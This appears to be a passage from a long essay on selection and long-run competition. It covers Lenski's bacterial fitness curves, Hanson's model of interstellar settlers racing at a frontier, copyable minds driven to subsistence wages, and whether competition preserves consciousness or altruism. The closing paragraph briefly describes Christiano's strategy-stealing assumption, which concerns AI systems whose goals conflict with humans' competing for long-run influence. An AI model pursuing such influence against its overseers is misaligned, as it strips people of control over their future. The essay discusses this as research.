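The hyperbolic curve can never exceed 1.7007. The power law has no upper limit, but its gains take longer and longer. Once t is large, each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by about 7 percent.

| Generation | Hyperbolic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
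| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski preferred the power law because it fit the data better and made better predictions. When they fitted both curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbolic curve consistently underestimated later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately.

They also derived the power law from two processes that biologists had already seen in the experiment. Lineages with different helpful mutations compete, so many of these mutations are lost. Helpful mutations also tend to add less fitness to bacteria that are already fit. The resulting model correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster.

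Lenski and colleagues then tested the curves on new data. They ran more than 1,100 contests with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, using the nine populations in which they could measure fitness reliably. Average fitness rose by 5.1 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 percent and the hyperbolic curve 1.3 percent. All nine populations improved in both halves of the period.

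More recent observations suggest that selection is still changing at least one population in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment. In *LTEE Updates* (2025), the laboratory manager Alexa Morton describes a population whose colonies are normally white on a test plate. At generation 80,000, about one colony in a hundred was red. About half were red 500 generations later, and by generation 80,767 all 54 colonies were red. The colour itself does not affect fitness in the experiment, so the red bacteria probably also carried a helpful mutation. A rise from 1 to 50 percent in 500 generations implies an advantage of about 0.9 percent per generation, though this estimate is very rough because the starting count was a single red colony.

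Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The pattern held in both the simplest and the most complex environments tested. These results suggest that it does not depend on the details of bacterial biology.

### Can a curve show that improvement is unlimited?

A fitted curve cannot prove that fitness has no limit, because a different curve with a ceiling far above present fitness could match the same data. Lenski and colleagues argue that the power law is at least physically plausible, since even after millions of generations it would imply growth rates that some bacteria already reach in ideal conditions. This makes it believable that fitness could keep improving for a very long time.

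Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, found that a slowing fitness curve gives little information about its cause. A model can produce such a curve even if mutations do not affect one another and the population just uses up a limited supply of helpful ones.

About half of the mutations appeared after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising much more slowly. Good and Desai estimated that fewer than 30 of the roughly 60 mutations they counted were neutral, so most were probably helpful. These counts narrow the choice of models and fit one in which the benefits of new mutations shrink quickly at first and then stay about the same.

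Models that fit the same observations can give very different predictions for the distant future. If the gain of 5.1 percent repeated every 20,000 generations, fitness would increase about tenfold between generations 60,000 and 1,000,000. Under the power law, it would increase by only about 31 percent.

Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured more directly how many improvements were available by inserting DNA into every gene of bacteria from different stages of the experiment. Over 50,000 generations, the share of harmful insertions changed little, but the share of beneficial ones fell sharply, which helps explain why progress slowed. Insertions usually disrupt a gene, though, so they miss many of the subtle changes that smaller mutations can make, and the result does not show that improvements are running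 out altogether.

The choice of fitness measure can also matter. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compared fitness per generation with fitness per daily growth cycle. In a simulation, fitness per cycle levelled off while fitness per generation kept rising. In the data from Lenski's experiment, both measures show the same long-term trend, but they rank the twelve populations differently at almost every time point.

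Short experiments can make fitness seem closer to a ceiling than it is. *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations* reports six bacterial lineages whose fitness rose quickly for about 500 generations and then stayed fairly stable for another 500, which the paper interprets as approaching a plateau. In Lenski's experiment, almost two-thirds of the fitness gain over 50,000 generations came in the first 5,000, and a shorter study could easily have missed the rest.

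### Forecasts without an end state

Even if a population has no equilibrium, a forecaster can often predict which way selection will push it next. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the forecaster can tell from the shares and payoffs that paper will increase first. In Lenski's experiment, the forecast that fitness would keep rising was correct for all nine populations tested.

Rates are harder to predict, and individual populations are harder to predict than averages. The power law came fairly close to the average gain after generation 40,000, but typical pairs of populations still differed in fitness by several percent. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that none of the others can use, and nothing in the average trend indicated that this would happen.

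A forecast can also set bounds on each type's share of the population. If gains and losses are equal in the rock-paper-scissors model, V, the product of the three shares, never changes. A population that starts with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent has a V of 0.03, so no type can fall below about 18 percent or rise above about 52 percent. In a finite population, chance would gradually change V, and shares could then move outside these bounds.

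The average over a cycle can be predictable too. After a full cycle, each type's share is back where it started, so its growth rate averages zero over the cycle. With equal gains and losses, the population's average fitness is always zero, so each type's fitness must also average zero. This is possible only if each type makes up one-third of the population on average. The mixed state is therefore a good forecast of the long-run average, even though the population never settles there.

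In the equation, each type's average share over time never settles when losses exceed gains. If losses are twice gains (a = 2b), each period of dominance takes up about half of the time elapsed by its end, so the average keeps moving between about 14 and 57 percent. For a real population, the better forecast is that only one type will eventually remain, but which one may depend on chance.

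## Settlers racing across space

In the *E. coli* experiments, strains on an undisturbed plate competed only along the borders between their patches. Settlers spreading from star to star would also compete along a border, but with unclaimed territory beyond it. There, selection may favor lineages that travel fast over those that have many offspring.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out what frontier settlers would be like. He used the results partly to consider whether an alien civilization might already have passed by Earth, and also as a forecast about human descendants.

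In the model, space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases", such as stars, that hold usable resources. A seed is any vessel that can start a colony. After a seed lands at an oasis, its colony grows by using the resources there, then launches more seeds. Whoever lands first owns the site, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model also assumes that colonies have different strategies, are free to follow them, and pass them on to the colonies they found, that technology has stopped improving, and that the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

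### The leading-edge condition

A colony has to choose how long to stay and how far to send its seeds. Let R be the resources it can spend on seeds after s years, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive a flight of x light-years. The average number of successors per colony is then

G = R(s) / (C × A(x)).

If seeds fly at speed v, a generation takes T = s + x/v years. Colonists at the front follow the strategy that maximizes x/T, the distance gained per year, while keeping G at 1 or more.

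Suppose colonies at the front had ten successors each. A colony could launch seeds earlier or aim them farther, trading some successors for speed, without its lineage dying out. Its descendants would then reach the empty sites first. Lineages can keep making this trade until G, the average number of successors per colony, falls to 1. At a stable front, therefore, an average of only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. A strategy with G below 1 would be faster still, but lineages that followed it would die out.

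The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. Seeds fly at half the speed of light (c), and 90 percent of those still flying fail in every 10 light-years. For one seed to arrive, 10 must set out on a flight of 10 light-years, 100 on a flight of 20, and 1,000 on a flight of 30.

| Years at the site | Seeds the colony can launch | Flight that leaves one survivor | Years per generation | Average speed |
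|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 light-years | 50 | 0.20c |
| 40 | 100 | 20 light-years | 80 | 0.25c |
| 55 | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 115 | 0.26c |
| 100 | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 180 | 0.22c |

The best of these strategies is to stay 55 years and fly 30 light-years. If a colony stayed as long but aimed its 1,000 seeds only 20 light-years away, it would have ten successors, but its lineage would advance at 0.21c. After 1,000 years the lineage would be about 50 light-years behind the front, landing among sites that others already own. If the colony aimed its seeds 40 light-years away, its lineage would advance at 0.30c but shrink by 90 percent every generation.

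The table also shows when colonists should leave. The example assumes that a seed faces the same risk of dying in every light-year. The longest flight that leaves one survivor is then proportional to the logarithm of N, the number of seeds launched. For a given flight speed, colonists advance fastest by maximizing (ln N)/s, the colony's average growth rate since landing. This average rises while the current growth rate is above it and peaks when the current rate falls to match it, which is when colonists should leave.

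Frontier colonists therefore don't launch until local growth has started to slow. Hanson concludes that if the first settlers behaved the same way, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth there slowed. So far in human history, growth has tended to speed up.

A real front would be curved, at least at first. In the example, a front that moves from 1,000 to 1,030 light-years from its origin has about 6 percent more area to fill, so each colony needs 1.06 successors instead of one. Colonists would have to move slightly more slowly to produce the extra successors. The correction shrinks as the front moves farther from its origin.

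### Hardier seeds

With so many seeds lost in flight, frontier colonists would pay a great deal for seeds that survive better. Suppose a colony launches a trillion seeds and one arrives. Under constant mortality, the chance of surviving a flight is an exponential function of the failure rate multiplied by the distance. Halving the failure rate halves the exponent, which means taking the square root of the number of seeds required:

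√(10¹²) = 10⁶, and √(10⁶) = 10³.

A trillion plain seeds are therefore worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. A colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources per seed on the first doubling, and up to a further thousand times as many on the second. If it launched only 1,000 plain seeds, as in the table, halving the failure rate would justify spending about 32 times as much per seed.

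The simplifying assumption of constant mortality works at the very front but fails behind it, where many sites are occupied. A seed there would always do better to fly on toward emptier space than to land, so none would ever land. Hanson therefore assumes in much of the analysis that mortality rises during a flight, which makes seeds stop before the risk becomes too high.

The model treats colonists as risk-neutral because selection favors risk neutrality in large lineages whose members face independent risks. Dust that destroys one seed, for example, usually misses the others. The model leaves out risks that affect a whole region, such as a gamma-ray burst. If these were common, selection at the front might favor some caution.

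### Infinite patience

Seeds land early or late by chance, so many lineages gradually fall behind the front. Far from the origin, the pattern of settlement may become a steady wave moving outward, with the same mix of behavior at any distance behind the front. The value of a new colony, measured by its prospects for descendants, then depends only on its distance from the front. A colony founded 100 light-years behind the front has the same value as one founded at that distance a million years later.

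Hanson describes these colonists as having infinite patience, but only about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. A colony should give up one successor at the front now for two at the front 10,000 years from now. Two successors near the colony's present site would be worth very little, because the front would be 2,600 light-years away by then.

This agrees with the result for families that reproduce by copying, whose discount rate equals the population growth rate. At a flat front each colony has one successor on average, so the population there does not grow and the discount rate is zero. But while patient families in a Malthusian economy built up the capital on their land, patient colonists at the frontier would spend their capital on launching seeds, with little concern for what remained.

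Hanson suggests that the result might apply to research, because a better seed design could travel forward with the wave. The model can't show this, since it assumes fixed technology.

The paper compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick tree trunks. Colonists would use up resources that support fast growth and skip slow projects, such as extracting much of a star's mass. Descendants who fell behind would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations.

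A slower second wave could follow and use what the first one left. If both started from the same place and the second moved at less than 79 percent of the first one's speed, it would always have covered less than half the volume the first had, because volume scales with the cube of speed and 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson considers the neglect of such waves perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis.

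### Why the forecast depends on failed coordination

Ten years later, Hanson described the same race in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter about life a million years from now. He estimates at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. The claim is modest, but Hanson considers it very good for a forecast that far ahead.

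The outcome depends on a "crucial era" that begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks its rules. As growth slows, these forces lose their technological advantage over settlers who left earlier, and those settlers get harder to reach each year. Once enough settlers with different strategies are moving away fast enough, Earth's region can no longer influence those at the front. If a strong government instead held all colonists to one set of goals for a million years, those goals would determine the pattern of settlement, and there would be little variation for selection to act on.

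The chapter's forecast depends on many generations of settlement, as well as the variation and inheritance that all selection requires. It also depends on how colonies pass on their behavior. If they inherit fixed habits, such as launching a certain number of years after landing, the model might predict their average behavior well but not how they respond to crowding. If a few lineages instead want to win the race above all else, the model should describe them better, because they will calculate the best response to each situation.

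The chapter also changes the picture of what the wave leaves behind, which could include developed colonies. A colony might not use quite all of its capital on seeds, and the people or machines that remain could give up the race and develop the site. Selection works against this only weakly, because diverting a tiny amount of resources at sites far from the front hardly slows a lineage. The colonists who stay would soon fill the region, and later arrivals could not displace them because even a moderately developed site would take fewer resources to defend than to conquer.

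Most of the settled volume would eventually be far behind the front. If Hanson is right about defense, the character of that volume depends on how frontier lineages treat the places they leave, which selection does little to determine. The chapter calls such choices "somewhat arbitrary". A lineage could therefore race as hard as any other and still have plans for the sites it leaves behind.

### How much would a happier civilization lose?

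In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman compared two civilizations that start expanding from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would capture almost as much of the universe as the Locusts, because they could race at nearly full speed and put off producing welfare until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

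The disadvantage for settlers who plan to create happy lives later is the extra weight of their instructions. A self-replicating probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a vast library of technical knowledge. The instructions might add one part in a billion to this data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass compared with its shielding, engines and factories, so the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

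Over 10 billion light-years, the shortfall is

10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light-years.

At close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive less than four days late. Differences in starting date, collisions with dust and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more.

The expansion of the universe ends the race before this penalty can decide the outcome. It carries galaxies more than about 15 billion light-years away out of reach, and over that distance the Locusts gain less than a fiftieth of a light-year on their rivals. If the two civilizations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to gain 10 light-years and begin to enclose their rivals. In an endless universe, they would eventually do so.

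The argument works only if settlers wait to use resources on enjoyment. Suppose a frontier colony in the earlier example used a tenth of its resources to make its members happy. It could then launch 900 seeds instead of 1,000, and they could fly 29.5 light-years instead of 30. The lineage's average speed would fall by about 0.7 percent, which is seven billion times Shulman's penalty. After about 4,100 light-years, a small fraction of the galaxy's width, it would be a full 30-light-year flight behind and would lose the frontier to settlers who postponed their enjoyment.

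Hanson replied in the comments that the strategy could work if the settlers first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used only sites too far behind to affect the race, but that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The two largely agree about the mechanics of the race but differ on whether long-range plans can survive it, which also matters for Shulman's wider question of whether altruists can match pure replicators.

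### Mutation and predators

The Eudaimonians' instructions have to survive copying. Shulman expects this to be much easier for digital information than for genes, because a probe can compare several copies and correct errors. If 1 percent of colonies changed their values in each generation, about 98 percent would still have the original values after two generations. Crossing 100,000 light-years in 30-light-year hops takes about 3,300 generations, after which only about 3 in 10¹⁵ would still have them. If the rate were one in a billion, nearly all lineages would keep their original values over the same journey.

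Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, modeled what happens if error correction fails and some probes start consuming others, with the equations biologists use for predators and prey. They found that the mutants would drive the original probes to extinction and spread through the galaxy in their place. So even rare errors could be serious if they gave the mutants a large advantage.

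Such predators might have trouble reaching the front, though. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that they have to stop and replicate, as their prey do. If the original probes spread at the maximum speed, predators that arise on one side of the home system cannot catch the probes spreading on the other side. They could contain the expansion only if they arose in enough places to surround it. Mutation is therefore a greater threat to the settled interior, where the Eudaimonians plan to build their happy societies, than to the front.

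### Too few generations for selection

Hanson's frontier takes thousands of generations to cross a galaxy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a method that needs only two or three generations. A civilization would send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach, and each probe would then launch others to the stars around it. If the replicating part of each probe weighed 30 grams, the initial launch would use at most six hours of the sun's energy output.

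They argue that this would leave selection very little opportunity, and the formula for population shares supports their argument. With an advantage of 1 percent per generation, a type needs about 920 generations to grow from 1 to 99 percent of the population. Hanson's galaxy allows more than three times that many generations. But in two generations, even a 20 percent advantage would raise the type's share only from 1 to about 1.4 percent.

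The right account depends on how well seeds survive long flights. Hanson's chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single flight, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often. In the invented example, where 90 percent of seeds fail every 10 light-years, a flight of 1,000 light-years would require 10¹⁰⁰ seeds for one to survive on average. For one in a trillion seeds to survive 100,000 light-years, no more than 90 percent could fail every 8,300 light-years.

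Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of their design. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, travel beyond the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would become difficult. But space between galaxies contains much less matter than space within them, so failure rates near Earth may be a poor guide to those on most of a long voyage.

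Even probes that could fly the whole way without stopping might get farther by making stops. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that the expansion of the universe gradually slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched once at 0.5c can reach about 4 billion light-years. If it, or a successor built on the way, stops every billion years to regain its speed, it can reach 7.5 billion light-years, which encloses about six times the volume. The benefit is smaller for probes moving at nearly the speed of light.

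These stops would add generations, but only about 100 stops can happen in the roughly 100 billion years before galaxy clusters lose contact with one another. A type with a 1 percent advantage per generation would grow from 1 percent of the population to less than 3 percent in that time. Long-range settlement therefore weakens Hanson's forecast considerably unless the advantages are very large.

Settlers can compete even if there are few generations. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins. It can send equally heavy probes to the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster. The competition for space would then be largely decided before launch, and any selection among groups would have to happen at home.

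*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion. Its author guesses that competition on Earth will settle about 70 percent of humanity's long-term course, competition for the sun's energy about 30 percent, and competition between the stars almost none.

A poorer group might still win by surprise. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group sends probes to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c, and they arrive after 240 years. A poorer group launching immediately could reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. Collecting for less than 7 years would not be enough, and collecting for more than 40 would give the rich group too long a head start. As on Hanson's frontier, the group that times its departure best wins. The rich group could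 prevent this by taking the nearby stars itself.

### The speed of light

The speed of light limits how much more territory a group can reach by using extra resources. Sandberg gives a formula for the speed a group can reach if it makes some of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy with perfect efficiency. The table combines this formula with the rule in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) that the volume within reach grows with the cube of speed. The rule applies to probes that regain their speed along the way.

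| Total mass used per ton of probes | Speed | Share of the maximum volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tons | 0.866c | 65% |
| 4 tons | 0.968c | 91% |
| 10 tons | 0.995c | 98.5% |
| 100 tons | 0.99995c | 99.99% |

Burning 100 tons instead of 10 would add only about 1.5 percent to the volume, so a civilization with no rivals would have little reason to do it. In a race, the extra burn could be worthwhile, because the faster probe would reach a galaxy a million light-years away about 5,000 years sooner and could claim all of it.

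Dust, heat and radiation probably set a speed limit that ends this contest, because a collision destroys any probe that flies fast enough. Once both sides reach the limit, extra energy no longer helps either of them. A group could still launch more probes as "lottery tickets" in case its rival's probes fail, and this could use up any amount of resources. But Sandberg expects the fuel for a fast expansion to be a very small part of the resources the settlers could reach.

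The same limit weakens central control. A message that leaves home when the front is 1,000 light-years away catches up after about 1,350 years if the front moves at 0.26c, and after 10,000 years if it moves at 0.9c. A force sent to punish the settlers would take longer, and would never catch up if it had to stop and rebuild as often as they do.

### Defense and property rights

Both Hanson and Sandberg expect settled sites to be hard to take. Sandberg argues that defenders could destroy their resources before losing them, leaving an invader with a net loss. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* offers the guess that a developed star system could hold off an equally large attacker with a fifth of its energy. For roughly the first 20 years after a landing, before the settlers have built much, attackers might have the advantage.

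If defense is this strong, selection nearly stops once a site is settled. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that the first distribution of star systems could then last indefinitely, apart from trade and gifts. The Eudaimonians could safely wait to use what they had claimed.

If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, settlers would have to keep building weapons or use their resources before someone else took them. Shulman accepts that defense needs could interfere with very long-term plans, but replies that settlers could at least use a system's resources quickly for computation. However, Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early can reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰.

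Enforceable claims to empty sites would change Hanson's model more directly. If a lineage kept its share of the stars no matter when it arrived, it could send ten successors 20 light-years instead of one successor 30 light-years without losing any of that share. Selection would no longer favor speed, and lineages would have no reason to burn resources to travel faster.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses one way to enforce such claims. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI to stop the new colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The AI would travel with the settlers, so the long delay in messages from home would matter less. Armstrong and Sandberg's method of settlement would make this easier, since an AI that goes through only two rounds of copying is less likely to change.

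The arrangement would have to cover nearly everyone from the start. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a single group that escapes control and keeps expanding can undo every success at controlling the others, and that this becomes more likely as colonies multiply and spread apart. Sandberg, who expects much less waste than Hanson, also thinks groups need to agree on ground rules before they lose contact.

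## Minds that can be copied, and what they would come to want

A mind that runs as software could produce successors without having to land and build first, as a space settler must, or wait for a child to grow up, as a human parent must. Bostrom describes how someone might make such a mind by freezing a human brain, slicing it, scanning the slices, using software to reconstruct the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and simulating the whole network on a large enough computer. Bostrom calls this uploading, and Hanson calls the result an em, short for emulation. No one has yet uploaded a human brain.

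A copy of an upload starts with all the original's memories and skills, and the two then diverge as they have different experiences. A human couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom points out that a copied upload doesn't need to grow up, so a population of uploads could double in days or less. Going from one mind to 8.6 billion takes 33 doublings, which would take 957 years at one doubling per 29-year human generation but less than eight months at one a week.

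### Why income per mind falls

Expansion into space could not keep up with such growth. If resources are evenly spread and settlers move outward at the speed of light, the resources within reach after t years are proportional to t³. That total grows by about 3 percent a year in year 100 but only 0.3 percent in year 1,000. A population growing at a steady 1 percent a year would outpace its resources from year 300 on. Between years 300 and 1,000, resources would multiply by 37 and the population by about 1,100, leaving each mind with about a thirtieth of what it had in year 300.

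Bostrom concludes that unless society limits reproduction, average income among uploads will fall until they can no longer afford to reproduce often. A welfare program that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. People have avoided the Malthusian condition for two centuries because they reproduce slowly and want fewer children than they could support, but neither would restrain uploads that want copies. A review on the economics website Econlib calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but accepts it for minds that people can copy like software.

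Hanson gets the same result from the labor market. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs: renting and running the hardware for one em, training an em for the job (divided by the number of trained copies), and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

Suppose the hardware for a year's work costs $1,000 and training costs $1 million. If ten copies share the training cost, each must earn at least $101,000 that year to break even. If a million copies share it, each needs only $1,001. While pay is higher than that, someone can profit by running another copy. Two willing competitors per type of job are enough to bring wages down, even though most minds may hate the idea of copying themselves.

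Humans could not live on such wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument about AI that can do all human work, which is that investment cannot create more land or energy, so these would eventually limit what labor can earn. It estimates about a two-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 100 years, but notes that people could still live well on other income. Hanson similarly expects humans who own property to get rich quickly, even as their share of total wealth falls.

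### Which minds employers would copy

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) applies standard economics to a world where brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap. Hanson assumes that ems can run at different speeds but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also expects other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. That now looks unlikely, because AI software has advanced quickly since 2016 while brain emulation has not. Hanson's argument about wages applies to any mind that people can copy cheaply, but his predictions about personality apply only to minds that are still recognizably human.

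Hanson estimates that almost all wages will have fallen to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time companies have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks. Wages could then still be up to four times that cost. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), discusses whether near-subsistence wages are 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and interprets Hanson as hinting at 50 percent. An em earning 50 percent above subsistence could spend a third of its income on things other than staying alive, compared with about a hundredth at 1 percent above.

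Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan", and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans, equal in number to about one in eight million people alive today, to earn most wages. When wages are close to costs, a small difference in productivity can decide whether a clan exists. A human who produces 5 percent less than a colleague may just have a smaller house, but an em in the same position may not cover its rent.

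Selection through differences in growth would have little time to act. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, with the economy doubling every few weeks. To go from 1 to 99 percent of the population in two years, a type would have to grow about 9 percentage points a week faster than the rest. That is a very large advantage even in an economy that doubles every three weeks, which grows at a rate of about 23 percent a week. But employers can compare candidates and order a million copies of the best one right away, so the result depends more on how well they choose than on the number of generations.

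Hanson predicts that ems will work perhaps 12 hours a day, and that they will tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm, religious and married, because people with these traits are more productive. The traits are the least certain part of the forecast, because a trait that accompanies productivity in humans may not cause it. For example, people might marry because they are already stable and well paid, in which case an employer who can test copies at work would have no reason to prefer the married ones.

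Hanson's prediction about attitudes to death has a clearer economic basis. He expects ems to do most work through "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire once the task is done. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. A mind that refused to work this way because it saw the end of a spur as death would be too expensive for most jobs. The minds that spread would see it as choosing not to remember a day.

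Ems would be poor in the sense that much of their income would go to staying alive, but Hanson expects them to be free of hunger, pain and disease and to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. He thinks competition would weaken their interest in art, sex and parenting but not remove it, since nobody would know how to cut a whole capacity out of a brain without damaging the rest.

Econlib (2016) objects that it is silly to discuss ems' love lives and religion, because employers would choose robot-like people to copy. They could do this without any advance in brain design, as long as the people available for scanning varied enough. Hanson's evidence from ordinary successful people does not rebut the objection, because someone choosing 1,000 minds out of eight billion can look for very unusual ones.

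### Minds without consciousness, and work without enjoyment

Bostrom drops the assumption that minds must stay whole. In the first of two scenarios, neuroscience advances until uploads can separate their mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, which creates pressure to standardize. An upload then has less and less reason to do its own thinking. It can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, hire a language module to express its thoughts, and let an executive module read its goals and manage its affairs.

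Uploads that keep these abilities for themselves may enjoy using them, but they are less efficient than uploads that outsource them, and over time they lose out. Eventually there may be no conscious mind left to benefit from the society's great wealth and technology. Bostrom compares the result to a company, which can be complex and productive but which most people do not think feels anything.

In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing anything they enjoy. Humans enjoy humor, love, games, music and friendship because these helped their ancestors reproduce. These activities may not help minds reproduce in an economy of uploads, where the fittest way to live might be constant, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

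Bostrom offers both scenarios as reasons not to trust evolution to produce good results, without claiming that either will happen. Either could happen even if nobody preferred the outcome. He argues that the only remedy may be to change which traits help minds survive and multiply.

The outsourcing scenario depends on whether mental modules work well separately. If a mathematics module has to be tailored to a language module, and both to an executive module, the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this. The human brain may be organized as it is only because neurons are slow and because nobody can copy parts of it or link it to other brains at high speed. Hanson's ems face the same economic pressure but keep most of their human nature, because he assumes that their era ends before anyone learns to split minds into modules.

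In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests another reason consciousness might survive. If any intelligent agent that models itself and the world is conscious, competition cannot remove consciousness without also removing abilities that agents need to compete. Carlsmith treats this as an open question and is less hopeful about pleasure. An agent could pursue its goals effectively without enjoying them, so competition could remove pleasure even if it cannot remove consciousness.

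### Would display preserve play and art?

Humans and other animals do many things that seem to have no practical use. Some of these may be ways to show qualities that others cannot observe directly. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy because an unhealthy bird could not spare the energy to grow one. Jokes, dancing and poetry may similarly show intelligence or energy. If future minds also need to prove their qualities, competition might preserve art instead of removing it.

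Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that uploads would keep worthwhile forms of display. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads do not need mates to reproduce. Second, uploads may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditing firm might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, the displays that survive can be worthless. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

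Hanson likewise expects ems to show off less than people do, because they will be poorer and know each other better. An employer who has worked with a thousand copies of the same person learns little from seeing another one perform. But Hanson expects clans to pay young ems to do impressive things that many older copies can then brag about. Some showing off would therefore continue, but a million copies could brag about the same performance, so most of them might never perform.

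In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a better reason why play might survive, one that applies even when nobody is watching. Millidge argues that play and curiosity evolved because they lead animals to explore, and that affection, anger and a sense of honor help groups cooperate and punish cheats. These drives came from harsh competition, so more of it might produce similar drives in artificial minds.

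But the argument assumes that many agents of roughly equal power meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, and cannot calculate exactly when cheating would pay. Millidge acknowledges that AI minds might be able to read each other's thoughts, merge, or do these calculations. They could then cooperate without anything resembling human values. Copying also weakens the case for widespread curiosity, because one copy can explore and others can start with what it learned.

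### Would descendants simply want descendants?

In a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers what would replace the human feelings that do not survive. He starts from the idea that evolution selects creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible, at least in the environments where they evolved. They do not have to think about this goal. Humans have a mix of appetites and habits that used to produce this behavior, but many no longer do.

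In a changing environment, a simple goal can guide behavior better than a set of habits. Suppose one em habitually accepts every offer to make more copies, while another wants as many long-run descendants as possible. They act alike while hardware is cheap. If rents rise sharply, the first keeps copying itself and goes bankrupt, while the second waits. Hanson predicts that with enough selection, descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value more descendants.

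Hanson expects this under many kinds of society. If mobs punish people who break norms, selection will favor those who please mobs in order to have descendants. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favor those who gain influence over the government. The same applies if whole teams reproduce together. Hanson adds that there may be several equilibria, and that in some the behavior that maximizes reproduction might also serve other values. But he doubts that anyone could maintain such conditions for long.

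Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on aligning AI with human goals, replies to this kind of forecast that people who want a good distant future have reason to survive, gather resources and leave successors who share their aims, just as people who only want descendants do. Altruists, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, can expand first and make people happy later. Selection therefore favors patience over selfishness and wouldn't be expected to remove altruism.

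Little in evolutionary history looks like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals rarely plan backward from distant goals, so evolution had to give them immediate desires for food, sex and status. Parents also cannot pass on their values accurately, so even a patient altruist may have selfish grandchildren. Minds that plan well and make exact copies of themselves would face neither obstacle.

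In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) develops the idea for competition between humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent one that gains about as much influence. This influence must be flexible, meaning its owners can later use it for whatever they want.

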